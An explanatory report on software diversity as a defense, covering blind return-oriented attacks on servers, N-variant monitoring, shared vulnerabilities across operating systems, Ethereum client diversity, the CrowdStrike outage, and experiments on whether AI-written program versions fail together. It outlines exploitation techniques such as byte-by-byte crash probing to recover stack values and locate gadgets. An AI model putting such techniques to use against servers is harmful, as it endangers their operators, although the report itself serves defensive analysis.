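Attackers can learn a server's memory layout even if the server never sends them any of its memory contents. In *Hacking Blind* (2014), Bittau, Belay and colleagues attacked 64-bit Linux servers using only information about whether a request caused a crash.

Their tool overwrites a single byte of a value stored on the stack with a guess. The server keeps running if the guess matches the byte already there and normally crashes if it doesn't, so the tool can recover the whole value one byte at a time, as in the attack on scrambling keys. By 2014, 64-bit Linux was randomizing 28 bits of an address, fewer than Shacham and colleagues had expected. Blind guessing would still have taken about 134 million requests on average, while the byte-by-byte method took about 640.

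The attacker also needed no copy of the program. Once the tool knew where some of the code was, it tried addresses until it found enough gadgets to make the server send back its own code. It succeeded against all three test servers:

| Target | What the attacker lacked | Requests | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| nginx, a web server | The compiled program | 2,401 | 1 minute |
| MySQL, a database server, with a vulnerable encryption library | The compiled program | 3,851 | 20 minutes |
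| A small server written by a colleague | Both the source code and the compiled program | 1,950 | 5 minutes |

The small server is a simple test of whether keeping code secret hides a flaw. Bittau and colleagues knew only that the server answered a short message and closed the connection when it received a very long one, which was enough to start the attack. But it was a toy program with a simple overflow, and a subtler flaw might have been harder to notice from outside.

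Bittau and colleagues also concluded that running a less common Linux distribution offers little protection against this kind of overflow. The same version of nginx, compiled on three Debian releases, contained 206, 255 and 323 gadgets, and its code began at three different addresses. A list of gadgets prepared for one build would fail on the others, but the blind attack doesn't need a list.

They recommend that the server randomize all its code and choose a new layout after every crash. The MySQL server did only the second. It restarted from scratch after a crash, but its main program stayed at a fixed address, as was then usual on Linux, so the attacker could start there. When a server does both, the attack fails because the new layout after each crash makes what the attacker has learned useless.

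A delay after each crash is a weaker defense. The team wrote a version of the nginx attack that needed fewer than 1,000 requests. With a 30-second pause after each crash, it would finish in about eight hours, and a small site might not notice an attack that ran overnight.

### Variants that need no secret

Guessing, reading and crash-testing all work by discovering a secret. *N-Variant Systems* (Cox, Evans and colleagues, 2006) describes a defense that doesn't depend on a secret. The defense runs two or more variants of a program side by side, copies every input to each and compares their behavior. The variants differ so that an input that takes over one must cause a visible failure in another.

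In the simplest case, memory addresses begin with 0 in one variant and with 1 in the other. Even an attacker who knows exactly how the system works has to choose an address that begins with 0 or 1.

Cox and colleagues did the same for injected code. They put the tag 10101010 before every instruction in one variant and 01010101 in the other, and the system does not run an instruction with the wrong tag. Both variants receive the same input, so injected code can carry the right tag for only one of them, and the attack fails even if the tags are public.

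Their argument requires two properties. The first, which they call normal equivalence, is that the variants stay in corresponding states on harmless input. If the variants diverge, the monitor raises false alarms, or an attacker may be able to make them diverge and then compromise one without the other failing. The second, detection, is that any attack of the chosen type that compromises one variant must make another fail in a way the monitor detects.

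The guarantee covers only the chosen type of attack. If an attacker can change part of an address without touching its first bit, the altered address may be valid in both variants. Tagging instructions doesn't stop code reuse, because the reused instructions already have the right tags.

To catch an attack before it does damage, the team modified the Linux kernel to compare the two variants whenever they made a system call, which is a request to the operating system, such as to write a file or send a reply. The kernel carries out the request only if both variants make it. An attack covered by the guarantee can still stop the service, but it can't steal or change data. Programs that use threads can cause false alarms, because the two variants may run their threads in different orders.

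Running everything twice has a price, which Cox and colleagues measured with the Apache web server on a single machine:

| Setup | Response time, light load | Data served per second, full load |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Apache | 2.35 ms | 9.70 MB |
| Two variants with different addresses | 2.77 ms | 5.06 MB |
| Two variants with different instruction tags | 3.02 ms | 3.55 MB |

Users would barely notice the difference on a lightly loaded server, but a busy one loses about half its capacity or more because it does every calculation twice.

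### The multicompiler under attack

The most demanding tests of compiler-made variants also ran them side by side. Galois' *Protecting Applications with Automated Software Diversity* describes a project for the US defense research agency DARPA in which the multicompiler produced variants for a monitored system of this kind. A separate team attacked programs containing buffer overflows, memory disclosures like the Heartbleed bug and other common memory errors. The attackers had the source code, a description of the vulnerabilities and every compiled variant. Later they also received the contents of each running variant's memory.

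The other team failed to exploit the vulnerabilities. This is much stronger evidence than a count of surviving gadgets, since the attackers had more information than Snow's program could have collected. However, the result comes from the developers' own summary, which doesn't report how many attacks the other team tried or how long they spent on them.

The goals were to limit the slowdown to about 10% for the monitor and another 10% for the compiler's changes. In tests with Apache, most of the changes, applied together, stayed within those limits. These figures apply only if the computer has enough spare processors and memory to run all the variants, so they leave out much of the extra hardware the variants need.

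Some uses of the multicompiler make programs far slower. *Protecting Cryptographic Libraries against Side-Channel and Code-Reuse Attacks* (2024) reports that a program can run up to eight times slower with random memory accesses inserted to hide timing differences, from which an attacker might work out an encryption key. Inserting do-nothing instructions slows the program much less. Murphy, Larsen and colleagues report in *Software Profiling Options and Their Effects on Security Based Diversification* that the compiler can remove much of this slowdown if it first measures which parts of the program run most often.

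Adding more differences to a set of variants can easily weaken it. In *Composition Challenges for Automated Software Diversity*, Davis, Larsen and colleagues (2016) found combinations of techniques that an attacker could defeat even though each technique was secure by itself. Cox and colleagues had warned of this problem, writing that to keep the guarantee for a given type of attack, the system needs a pair of variants that differ only in the feature that detects it. Their general method therefore uses three variants for two such features and four variants for three features.

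An AI model rewriting source code would change many things at once, without such control over the differences. Its variants might still behave differently under attack, but nobody could prove that they would, the way Cox and colleagues could for addresses.

### What rewriting source code would have to add

These methods mostly deal with memory errors: buffer overflows, memory disclosures and the use of memory after the program has released it. Every variant still contains the errors, but exploiting them becomes harder or raises an alarm.

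Randomization can also protect against some flaws other than memory errors. In cross-site scripting, an attacker gets a trusted website to send the attacker's code to other users, for instance by posting it in a comment. Le Goues and colleagues describe a defense that randomizes the tags in a web page. An attacker who can't guess the tags can't make the comment pass for part of the trusted page, so the browser can restrict what the comment does. Like scrambling instructions, this works because the attack has to include something that the defender can secretly rename.

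A request for someone else's invoice uses the same format and invoice number that legitimate customers send, so renaming them would lock those customers out too. Even cross-site scripting may survive randomization, because it usually comes from a failure to clean up untrusted input, and Lundquist, Mohan and Hamlen (2016) point out in *Searching for Software Diversity* that low-level variants are likely to keep that failure.

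They proposed to generate many programs from a specification instead. AI models couldn't yet write large programs, and the proposal relied on program synthesis, in which software searches for code that meets a formal description. They also recognized the main weakness of this approach, which is that a synthesized program can meet its specification and still be insecure. For example, a specification for a sorting program requires ordered output, but it probably doesn't list all the vulnerable library functions that the program must avoid. An AI model working from an incomplete description has the same problem.

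Le Goues and colleagues tried to repair flaws automatically. When their system detects an attack, it uses information from the attack to generate possible patches with an evolutionary algorithm, then tests them. It repaired bugs in real programs for less than $8 each in computing costs. But it has to detect an attack before it can start, and the invoice request doesn't crash anything or otherwise look like an attack.

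Running versions with different source code side by side could supply that alarm. If two versions of the invoice server check permission and a third does not, the first two refuse an unauthorized request, the third sends the invoice, and the monitor detects the disagreement. Cox and colleagues suggested such a mixed system, with two Apache variants that use different memory addresses and a third machine running Microsoft's web server. The Apache pair would be certain to detect one class of memory attacks, and the Microsoft server might reveal attacks on application logic.

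Comparing such different programs is difficult because their outputs also differ in harmless ways, such as the wording of an error page. Cox and colleagues describe an earlier project that compared only the status codes of two web servers, so it would have missed an attack that changed the page but not the status code. A stricter comparison catches more attacks but raises more false alarms. If all three versions of the invoice server lack the permission check, they will all send the invoice, and the comparison will find no difference.

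## What deployed software shows about diversity and uniformity

Different organizations write competing products to do the same job, so public vulnerability records for those products give a rough estimate of how often separately written programs share a flaw.

### Flaws that operating systems share

Garcia, Bessani and colleagues (2013), in *Analysis of operating system diversity for intrusion tolerance*, studied 2,270 vulnerabilities reported between 1994 and 2011 in 11 server operating systems. Their data came from the US National Vulnerability Database, which lists the products each flaw affects. They compared every pair of systems, first on all flaws and then only on those an attacker could exploit over a network on a server without optional applications.

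| Flaws in | That also affect | All flaws | Network flaws, no applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows 2008 | Windows 2003 | 282 of 334 (84%) | 40 of 56 (71%) |
| OpenBSD | FreeBSD | 57 of 153 (37%) | 33 of 62 (53%) |
| Debian Linux | Red Hat Linux | 66 of 213 (31%) | 13 of 28 (46%) |
| Debian Linux | Windows 2003 | 1 of 213 (0.5%) | 1 of 28 (4%) |
| NetBSD | Ubuntu Linux | 0 of 143 | 0 of 46 |

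Garcia and colleagues point out that a stripped-down server shares far fewer flaws with other operating systems. It also has fewer unshared flaws, so the proportion shared does not necessarily fall. For example, an attacker with a network exploit for OpenBSD is more likely to find the same flaw in FreeBSD than one would estimate from the full list of flaws.

Most shared flaws come from copied code. Each version of Windows inherited large parts of the one before, and the BSD systems have a common ancestor. Systems from different families shared very few flaws. Of the 180 network flaws that affected more than one system, 130 affected two, 43 affected three and only seven affected four or more.

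Those seven flaws were in widely used services, a basic system function and the handling of internet protocols. Three involved TCP, the protocol behind most internet connections. These three could disrupt a service but not expose or alter its data. One of them affected six of the 11 systems, and Garcia and colleagues note that operating systems often reuse each other's TCP code.

Another of the seven flaws, from 2008, let attackers plant false addresses in domain name system servers. It affected three Linux systems and two versions of Windows. Garcia and colleagues attribute it to BIND, a popular name server, but Microsoft's separately written server was vulnerable too. The protocol identified each reply by a 16-bit number, which an attacker could guess, so a program could follow the standard correctly and still have the flaw. Vendors made guessing harder by having servers send each query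 from a random port.

Garcia and colleagues tested whether a defender could use such records to choose systems that won't share flaws in future. They chose sets of four using data up to 2009 and checked them against data from 2010 and 2011. One set (NetBSD, Solaris, Debian and Windows 2003) had no network flaws in common in those two years. This is a fairly weak test of the selection method, because almost any set that mixed families would have done as well in those years. The result does support the simpler advice to choose systems with different ancestry.

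The figures for Linux are probably too low. Garcia and colleagues acknowledge that their data would miss a flaw recorded under a kernel's name instead of an operating system's. In *On the Effectiveness of Software Diversity*, Han, Gao and Deng found that 71 of the 111 Linux flaws published in 2007, or 64%, affected several Linux systems, because these systems share a kernel. The Copy Fail exploit, which worked unchanged on four suppliers' systems, also fits the higher figure better.

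### Whether one exploit works on both products

Garcia and colleagues assumed that if two systems have the same flaw, one exploit works on both. They call this assumption pessimistic because the attacker may have to port the exploit. Han and colleagues checked the assumption for application software such as browsers, media players and web servers.

Han and colleagues' data included 2,627 entries for flaws in applications, and 2,037 of these each concerned only one product. They merged duplicates among the other 590, which left 410 distinct flaws. Only 29 of those affected products that could replace each other. For example, MagicISO and UltraISO, two programs for handling disc images, both failed to check the length of a file name in the same type of file.

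Han and colleagues found exploits for all the affected products in 20 of these 29 cases. In 14 of the 20, the same exploit worked on every product. Competing products rarely shared a flaw, but when they did, an attacker usually didn't need to modify the exploit. A file or web request that breaks one program can break another that reads the same format and has the same flaw. Some of these 14 exploits only crashed or froze the program, which is less useful to most attackers than taking control of it.

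Running one product on several operating systems, by contrast, left most flaws shared. In a random sample of 300 single-product flaws, 137 were in software that supported more than one operating system, and 116 of those 137 (85%) were present on more than one. Exploits that inject code and were written for one system still tended to fail on another, because memory layouts and system calls differ. The number that a program uses to request the same service changed even between Windows 2000 and Windows XP.

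Han and colleagues found no real attack in which one input worked on both operating systems, so a pair of copies running side by side, one on each system, is well protected. Separate machines are less well protected, because an attacker can find out which operating system each one runs and send the matching exploit. Attackers didn't need to port an exploit for some of these flaws. For example, one online game sent players' passwords unencrypted on every system it supported.

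Web applications, such as forums and online shops, accounted for 2,893 of the reported flaws (46%), even more than ordinary applications. Han and colleagues did not count how many of these affected competing products, but they found that changing the operating system seldom helps because the vulnerable code hardly interacts with it. Differences in other software, such as the browser, sometimes broke an exploit. Of 110 cross-site scripting attacks on a public list, 68 had different effects in different browsers.

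### What a count of reported flaws misses

These studies can count only the flaws that somebody found and reported. A researcher who finds a flaw in one product may not test its competitors, which makes products seem to share fewer flaws than they do. Garcia and colleagues found that the database did not list Red Hat for the TCP flaw that affected six systems, although Red Hat reported on its own website that some of its releases had the flaw. A report may also list a product that nobody has tested, which could make products seem to share more flaws than they do.

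Garcia and colleagues compared 17 releases of Debian and Red Hat and found that 85% of the possible pairs had no reported flaw in common. They warn, however, that the vulnerability database sometimes omits obsolete versions that are vulnerable. Old releases would be an easy source of variants, but they also tend to lack patches.

Popular products attract more scrutiny, so a rarely used product may have few known flaws because fewer people have looked for them. Similarly, a rise in vulnerability reports doesn't mean that a program has become worse. According to EconoTimes' *Consensys Plans Post-Quantum and AI Defense Push for Ethereum Clients* (2026), the team behind one program for the Ethereum network normally receives about 100 reports a year, but the number has risen sharply as AI has become better at finding flaws. Coffman and Gearhart (2019) say that software diversity is no cure-all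 because its effectiveness is hard to measure.

These counts may also be too optimistic for AI-made variants. Windows and OpenBSD have different designs, histories and programmers, whereas versions that one AI model writes from one specification differ much less.

### Ethereum's independent clients

Ethereum, a blockchain that keeps a shared record of transactions, deliberately runs several separately written versions of the same software. Its validators deposit some of the network's currency, ether, and vote on which blocks of transactions to accept. A block becomes final when validators with two thirds of the total deposits have voted for it. Each validator uses a consensus client to handle voting and an execution client to process transactions. Different teams have written several clients of each type.

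The two-thirds rule determines how much harm a faulty client can do:

| Faulty client's share of deposits | If its validators go offline | If they vote for an invalid chain |
|---|---|---|
| Below one third | The others can still finalize blocks | The others can still finalize the correct chain |
| One third to two thirds | Finalization stops | Neither chain can be finalized at first |
| Above two thirds | Finalization stops | The invalid chain becomes final |

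A bug in Prysm, Offchain Labs' consensus client, tested this arrangement on December 4, 2025. The company's *Mainnet postmortems* describes how nearly all computers running Prysm became overloaded after receiving votes from machines that were out of sync with the network. Prysm checked each vote by reconstructing an earlier state of the blockchain, and some of the overloaded computers attempted this more than 700 times at once.

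Voting participation fell to 75%, which suggests that validators running Prysm held about a quarter of the deposits. Over four and a half hours, the network missed 248 of 1,344 blocks, and validators lost about 382 ether in rewards. But the network never stopped finalizing (Data Always, 2025, *How the MEV Supply Chain Reacts to Circuit Breakers*). Offchain Labs credits client diversity with preventing a noticeable effect on users. The same bug in a client with more than a third of the deposits would have halted finalization.

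An earlier incident shows that independent clients can also fail together. In May 2023, votes for an old block overloaded both Prysm and a separately written client, Teku. Participation fell as low as about 31%, and the overload delayed finalization on two consecutive days, by four and nine voting periods of 6.4 minutes each. Prysm alone, with about 33% of the network, could not have caused such a drop.

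Lighthouse, another consensus client, kept working because it discarded the troublesome votes. Prysm's developers had designed their client to track many competing versions of the chain so that it could choose correctly if the network split. They concluded that Lighthouse's approach was better in this case but would have caused trouble in a real split. The difference that helped was in the clients' design, and a randomizing compiler would have kept the same design in every variant.

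Lighthouse has since become so common that it is itself a risk. Estimates of its share vary with the method:

- *Client diversity* (2025), on the Ethereum project's website, put it at 43% in October 2025.
- Offchain Labs cited a figure of more than 56% that December, after the Prysm bug.
- Ethernodes' *Ethereum Mainnet Statistics*, which counts computers instead of deposits, gives 55%.

All three are above one third. Flashbots' *A Consensus Layer Client Diversity Snapshot* found the same trend in a block sample. Between the first week of January and the second week of December 2025, the share of blocks from validators using only Lighthouse rose from 26% to 39%, while Prysm's share fell from 28% to 15%. Users can thus undo diversity by all moving to the client that seems most reliable.

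Keeping a client's share below two thirds doesn't fully protect the network from an invalid chain either. If finalization stops, Ethereum gradually reduces the deposits of validators that appear absent until the rest hold two thirds. On an invalid chain, the absent validators are the ones running correct software. Edgington (2026) warns in *Part 2* of a technical guide to Ethereum that this can let a faulty client with a smaller share finalize the invalid chain after a delay. If the faulty client had a 56% share, the other validators' deposits would have to shrink by about 36% for it to reach two thirds.

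When most validators follow an invalid chain, recovery is slow because validators risk a penalty if they vote for one chain and then switch to another. *Majority Fork Protection Through Distributed Validator Technology* describes one such case, in which one execution client kept producing valid blocks but the correct chain took about three weeks to regain two thirds of the deposits.

Security fixes from 2026 illustrate how much a client's share of the network matters to an attacker. *Open-Source Ethereum Execution Client Hyperledger Besu Resolves Security Vulnerability* (Faridi, 2026) reports that in July, Besu's developers fixed weaknesses that threatened the stability of machines running it. Besu runs on about 12% of the computers that Ethernodes counts, so an attack on it alone would probably have left the network working. *Sigma Prime Flags Lighthouse Beacon-Node Security Patch as High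 Priority* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Lighthouse's developers issued a high-priority security update in November. They had not published details of the flaws, but one that could shut Lighthouse down would have been enough to stop finalization.

Use of Ethereum's execution clients has become more evenly spread. Blockworks' *Coinbase confronts client diversity risk following Nethermind bug* reported in January 2024 that 84% of validators used Geth. Ethernodes now finds Geth on about 40% of computers, although the two figures aren't directly comparable because one counts validators and the other counts computers.

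Having several clients also helps developers find bugs, because they can give all the clients the same input and investigate any disagreement. But Shastry points out in *Trust No Single Witness* that no client in use can be assumed correct, so a disagreement doesn't reveal which one is wrong.

Separately written clients may still rely on the same networking code. *The triage is the product* (Baxevanis, 2026) describes how the Ethereum Foundation uses AI agents to search such code for flaws. The Block's *Ethereum Foundation says AI agents find real bugs* reports that one flaw the agents found could be used to remotely crash gossipsub, part of the libp2p networking software. If two clients include the same vulnerable library, an attacker can use one flaw against their combined share of the network. A defender who counts only client names will therefore overestimate the protection.

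### The CrowdStrike outage

A failure can spread widely when many machines depend on one supplier's component. On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty configuration file to Windows computers running its Falcon software. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million machines crashed, more than a hundred times as many as the Slammer worm was known to have infected. The crashes disrupted airlines, hospitals and banks. This was not an attack, but an attacker who controlled the same update system could have reached the same machines.

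CrowdStrike's own analysis traced the crash to a new file that used 21 input values when the program supplied only 20. When Falcon tried to read the missing value, it read past the end of the list. Falcon runs inside the Windows kernel, so its failure crashed the whole computer. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but many of the crashed machines needed repair by hand.

The affected machines made up less than 1% of all Windows computers, according to Microsoft. A component can cause widespread disruption without dominating the market if important organizations depend on it. The machines belonged to many different owners and ran many different applications, but this variety didn't protect them because they all received the same file. CrowdStrike stated that the file affected Falcon version 7.11 and all later ones, so machines whose owners had deliberately stayed a release or two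 behind crashed as well. Mac and Linux computers did not receive the file and kept working.

A rewritten version of Falcon that checked the number of inputs would not have crashed. CrowdStrike later adopted a much simpler remedy, which is to send such files to a small group of machines first and wait to see what happens. This makes some machines different from the rest for a few hours, without anyone having to maintain several versions of a program. It works well against accidents that show up at once, but does little against an attacker who waits until every machine has the flawed version.

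### Whether AI coding tools make software more alike

Software can become uniform without a dominant seller. By Hernandez-Castro and Rossman's measure, the world's 500 fastest supercomputers had an effective number of 1.27 operating systems in June 2013, even lower than the figure for desktop computers. The dominant system was free and open source, and most operators chose it even though they could have chosen another.

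AI coding tools may cause more programmers to make the same choices. In *LLMs Love Python*, Twist, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked language models to start projects that needed high performance, for which Python is usually a poor choice. The models still used Python in 58% of cases and never used Rust. They also tended to use popular libraries even when a task didn't need them. These were older models responding to test prompts, so the results show how the tools tend to behave but not whether the software that companies run has changed.

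If that tendency carries over into real projects, a flaw in a popular package will affect more programs. The choice of language has a more mixed effect. Moving a program from C to Python prevents most buffer overflows in its own code, but makes it depend on the same interpreter as millions of other programs.

AI also makes it easier to avoid shared packages. A programmer who needs to read dates in an unusual format can ask an agent for a short function instead of installing a library. Flaws in the library then don't affect the program, and an attacker who takes over the library can't use it to reach the program. But the programmer loses the library's years of testing and its security updates. Which tendency is stronger probably depends on the package, since a short function is easy to replace but few companies will want to write their own encryption library or database.

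Custom code may also be less varied than it appears. If thousands of programmers ask the same model for the same function, the model's recurring mistakes could end up in thousands of programs that have no package in common. A vulnerability database would list these as separate flaws in unrelated products, if it listed them at all. When a library has a flaw, its maintainers can publish one fix and users can check whether they have the affected version, but nobody keeps a list of the programs that contain a particular AI-written function.

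## Experiments on whether separately written versions fail together

Experiments can count every failure, whereas vulnerability records give only a rough idea of how often separate programmers make the same mistake. Researchers give the same specification to many programmers or AI models, run all the programs on the same inputs, and record which programs fail on which inputs.

### Twenty-seven programs written by students

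The best-known experiment of this kind is Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Twenty-seven students, 9 in Virginia and 18 in California, each wrote their own version of the same Pascal program without discussing it with one another. The program was part of a simple antimissile system. It took up to 100 radar points, checked 15 conditions (such as whether a set of points fits inside a circle of a given radius), and decided whether to launch an interceptor.

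Each program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared 241 output values per input with those of a well-tested reference program.

Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. If the programs had failed independently, there would have been only about 127 inputs with multiple failures, according to *Reliability via N-version programming?*, a post on Derek Jones's software engineering blog, Shape of Code. The difference is about 100 standard deviations, so chance can't explain it.

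Some programs written on opposite sides of the country still failed on the same inputs. One Virginia program failed on 323 inputs, and one California program failed on all 323.

Knight and Leveson found 45 faults, and about half involved more than one program. For example, one condition required checking whether three points lie on a straight line, which a programmer can do by testing whether the angle at one of the points is 0 or 180 degrees. More than one student forgot the 180-degree case. One of the resulting programs failed 231 times and another failed 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did.

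But programs with the same mistake did not always fail together. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves. This is correct in exact arithmetic, but not with the limited-precision comparison function that everyone had to use. Each of the four programs failed between 71 and 206 times because of this mistake, but two or more of them failed on the same input because of it only eight times.

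In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson report that faults in unrelated parts of two programs sometimes made both fail on the same input. So you can't tell how often two programs will fail together just from a list of the bugs in each.

The reply addressed criticism from Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and several of his former students, who had argued that a stricter development process would have removed most of the faults. The critics' own study of six programs had found only one identical pair among the 82 faults that the programmers removed before acceptance. Knight and Leveson answered that this figure counted faults, not shared failures. They also pointed to a NASA project in which four universities wrote 20 programs by a method much like the critics', and those programs did not fail independently either.

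They also objected that the 64-page specification for the critics' study prescribed algorithms in detail, which left the programmers little to do differently. The same objection applies to AI-written variants. A detailed specification can prevent misunderstandings, but it makes the versions more alike.

Knight and Leveson's data show that voting helps, and they did not conclude that it is useless. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000), in *N-version design Versus one Good Version*, calculated that a single program failed on about 698 inputs in a million on average, while a majority vote of three failed on about 37, a 19-fold improvement. The published failure counts imply that an average trio would have failed on only about one input in a million if the failures had been independent.

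### Forty-eight programs written by AI agents

Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus gave the same specification to five AI coding agents (Cursor, Claude Code, Codex, Gemini and OpenCode) for *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026). The agents used 23 models in total, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and some small open models. Each model wrote one program each in Pascal, Python and Rust, which makes 69 configurations.

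Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests. Twelve of the others produced no usable program, five crashed immediately and four gave a wrong answer. Ron and colleagues ran the 48 accepted programs on a million random inputs, as in the original experiment.

| | Students, 1986 | AI agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Programs tested | 27 | 48 |
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Average failures per program | about 700 | 387 |
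| Inputs on which two or more failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| The same, if failures were independent | about 127 | about 115 |
| Average failures of a voting trio | about 37 | 131 |

The AI programs were more reliable on average, and all 11 from Codex were flawless. Shape of Code cautions that the comparison may overstate AI's advantage, since later experiments with people also had much lower error rates than the 1986 one. Voting helped the AI programs much less, reducing average failures from 387.44 to 130.99, about a threefold improvement compared with 19-fold for the human-written programs.

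Most of the shared failures came from one geometric check. Three of the 15 conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, and the programs failed mainly on two of these. A program should find the smallest circle that contains all three points, but many of the AI programs calculated the circumcircle, the circle that passes through all three.

The circumcircle can be much larger than necessary. For the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), the smallest enclosing circle has a radius of 5, but the circumcircle has a radius of 13. A program with this mistake would therefore report that the points don't fit inside a circle of radius 6, although they do.

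A rarer fault resembles the students' mistake with cosines. Some programs written by Gemini 3.1 Pro compared an angle in a way that is correct in exact arithmetic but not with the limited-precision comparison function. Ron and colleagues attribute this fault to an ambiguity in the specification.

### How many of the AI programs shared the mistake

Ron and colleagues don't report the size of the largest group of programs that failed on exactly the same inputs, so it is derived below from their other figures.

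They found 121 pairs of programs with identical failures, and only 21 programs failed at all. If program A fails on the same inputs as B, and B on the same inputs as C, then A and C match too. The matching programs therefore form groups, and a group of n programs contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs:

- A group of 17 would contain 136 pairs, which is too many.
- A group of 15 would contain 105 pairs. The six remaining programs could add at most 15 more, which makes 120, one too few. Smaller groups fall further short.
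- A group of 16 contains 120 pairs, and one matching pair among the other five programs makes 121.

So 16 programs failed on identical inputs. Judging by the published breakdowns by language and agent, eight were in Rust, four in Python and four in Pascal, and every agent except Codex wrote at least one.

The remaining figures fit if these 16 programs failed on the same 419 inputs and two less reliable programs failed on those inputs and others. This reconstruction gives the right number of failing trios and the right average, 130.99.

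An attacker who chose one of those 419 inputs would therefore defeat at least 16 of the 48 programs, and probably 18. Random testing is unlikely to reveal the flaw. Each of the 16 failed on only about one random input in 2,400, so a program with the flaw had a 92% chance of passing 200 random tests.

The reconstruction also shows that the AI programs' failures were much more closely related than the students' when we count pairs of programs that fail together on an input. The students' total is 4,550 pairs, about 36 times what independence predicts, while the AI total is about 64,000, roughly 550 times the prediction. The table gives the opposite, misleading impression because it counts each input once, whether two programs fail on it or 18. By that count, the students' programs failed together on ten times as many inputs as expected, and the AI programs on fewer than four times as many.

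### What voting achieved

To test voting, Ron and colleagues formed all 17,296 possible trios from the 48 programs. A trio failed on an input if at least two of its programs failed. Of the trios, 11,844 (68%) never failed, compared with 56% of single programs. Ron and colleagues called this the strongest evidence so far that N-version programming with coding agents is useful.

Most of that success came from trios in which at least two programs never failed, since the third can't outvote them. With 27 flawless programs, there are 10,296 such trios, so 87% of the failure-free trios were certain to succeed however similar the faulty programs were. Only the other 1,548 depended on programs failing on different inputs. This breakdown is also derived from their figures.

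The threefold improvement in the average depends heavily on one very poor program, which failed on 10,469 inputs and accounted for more than half of all failures in the experiment. Without it, the average would be about 173 failures for a single program and, by the reconstruction above, about 123 for a trio, a reduction of less than a third. Voting works well against one unusually bad program but does little about a mistake that more than a third of the programs share.

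The 48 programs may be more useful during development than in a vote. On the 419 inputs, about 30 programs gave the right answer and 18 did not. A developer who compared their answers would have seen the disagreement and could have investigated, as Ethereum's developers do with their clients.

In a June 2026 mailing-list discussion of why AI-written programs might share mistakes, Tockey (2026, *N-version programming moves the goal posts*) argued that models learn from code written by people, so they should repeat common human mistakes. Jones (2026), replying under the same title, expected different models and languages to reduce the overlap, and suggested combining Chinese and American models. The group of 16 is evidence for Tockey's view, because it spans three languages and four agents.

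Tockey also thought the deeper problem was specifications that leave boundary cases undefined. Undefined cases explain some of the rarer faults but probably not the main one. The specification calls for a test of whether points fit inside a circle, and a program that uses the circumcircle performs a different test. Knight and Leveson likewise thought none of the shared faults in their experiment came from an ambiguous or incomplete specification.

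### Twelve models on 224 problems

One program with one awkward piece of geometry may not be typical, so Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) used 224 programming contest problems in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*. They left out problems that were too easy or too hard for most models, since these reveal little about whether programs fail in different ways.

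Nogueira and colleagues had twelve models, including GPT-4.1-mini, Claude 4.5 Haiku and DeepSeek-V3.2, each write five solutions to every problem for each combination of five languages and three prompts. They discarded the 41% of solutions that failed basic tests. Another 40% passed every test. The remaining 19% worked in general but failed on some inputs, so these could be used to study whether programs fail together.

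On ordinary inputs, 66% of the pairs of faulty programs shared significantly more failures than chance would produce. On edge cases, such as the largest input a problem allows, the figure was 72%. The average excess of shared failures also rose, from 2.04 standard deviations to 3.39.

Nogueira and colleagues then measured what fraction of the possible gain from voting the programs achieved. Suppose a single program solves a problem 80% of the time, and a vote of three would succeed 90% of the time if failures were independent. If the vote succeeds 84% of the time, it has achieved 0.4 of the possible gain. The table shows their results for different ways of choosing the programs.

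| Programs in the vote | Three programs | Five programs |
|---|---|---|
| Any combination | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| All from one model | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| All in one language | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| All from one type of prompt | 0.41 | 0.42 |

Voting raised average reliability from 0.88 for one program to 0.90 for three and 0.91 for five. When all the programs came from one model, going from three to five did not increase the share of the possible gain that voting achieved. Eckhardt and Lee's account of difficult inputs predicts this result.

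Mixing models helped more than anything else. By this measure, each of the twelve models did better combined with other models than with more copies of itself. The best pair for diversity was GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. Voting among their programs achieved 0.59 of the possible gain with three programs and 0.69 with five.

Programs written from different prompts failed together nearly as often as programs written from the same prompt. One prompt asked only for a solution, another told the model to reason step by step, and the third asked for something unconventional. This result is a problem for the LessWrong proposal to have one model write two versions of every function, since asking the model to be creative the second time may not change which mistakes it makes.

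Programs can also differ only superficially. Nogueira and colleagues examined about 650 faulty programs by hand. In one problem, which required working out whether values on a grid were connected, 34 faulty programs had 16 different patterns of failure. Most of these programs made the same mistake of relying on totals, such as the size of the grid, and ignoring how the values were arranged.

If a security flaw behaved like this, no single malicious input would work on every variant. But an attacker who understood the underlying mistake could probably find a separate input for each one.

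Votes among programs from the most reliable pair of models, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-OSS, had a reliability of 0.97, while the best single model, GPT-OSS, reached 0.98 alone. A company that cares only about its own program's reliability would therefore use only GPT-OSS. If every company did so, they would all be exposed to the mistakes GPT-OSS tends to make.

### Pairing human programs with AI programs

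Almeida and colleagues used three short contest tasks to test whether AI models fail on different inputs than people do. In 3n+1, the program finds the longest sequence that a simple arithmetic rule produces. In Factovisors, it checks whether one number divides the factorial of another. In Factors and Factorials, it finds the prime factors of a factorial.

They compared programs from their 14 models with programs that people had submitted to the Online Judge website before AI coding tools became common. Van der Meulen had used more than 2.5 million programs from the same site in *The Effectiveness of Software Diversity* (2008).

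Almeida and colleagues counted a pair of programs as failing only if both failed on the same input. They divided the failure rate of a single program by that of a pair, so a ratio of 100 means pairs fail 100 times less often. To see what happens with better programs, they removed the least reliable ones step by step. The table shows some results for programs with the same average failure rate. The last column gives the ratio that independent failures would produce.

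| Task and average failure rate | Two human programs | Two AI programs | One of each | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3n+1, 1 in 10,000 | 168 | 3,345 | 6,342 | 10,000 |
| Factovisors, 1 in 100,000 | 212 | 119 | 407 | 100,000 |
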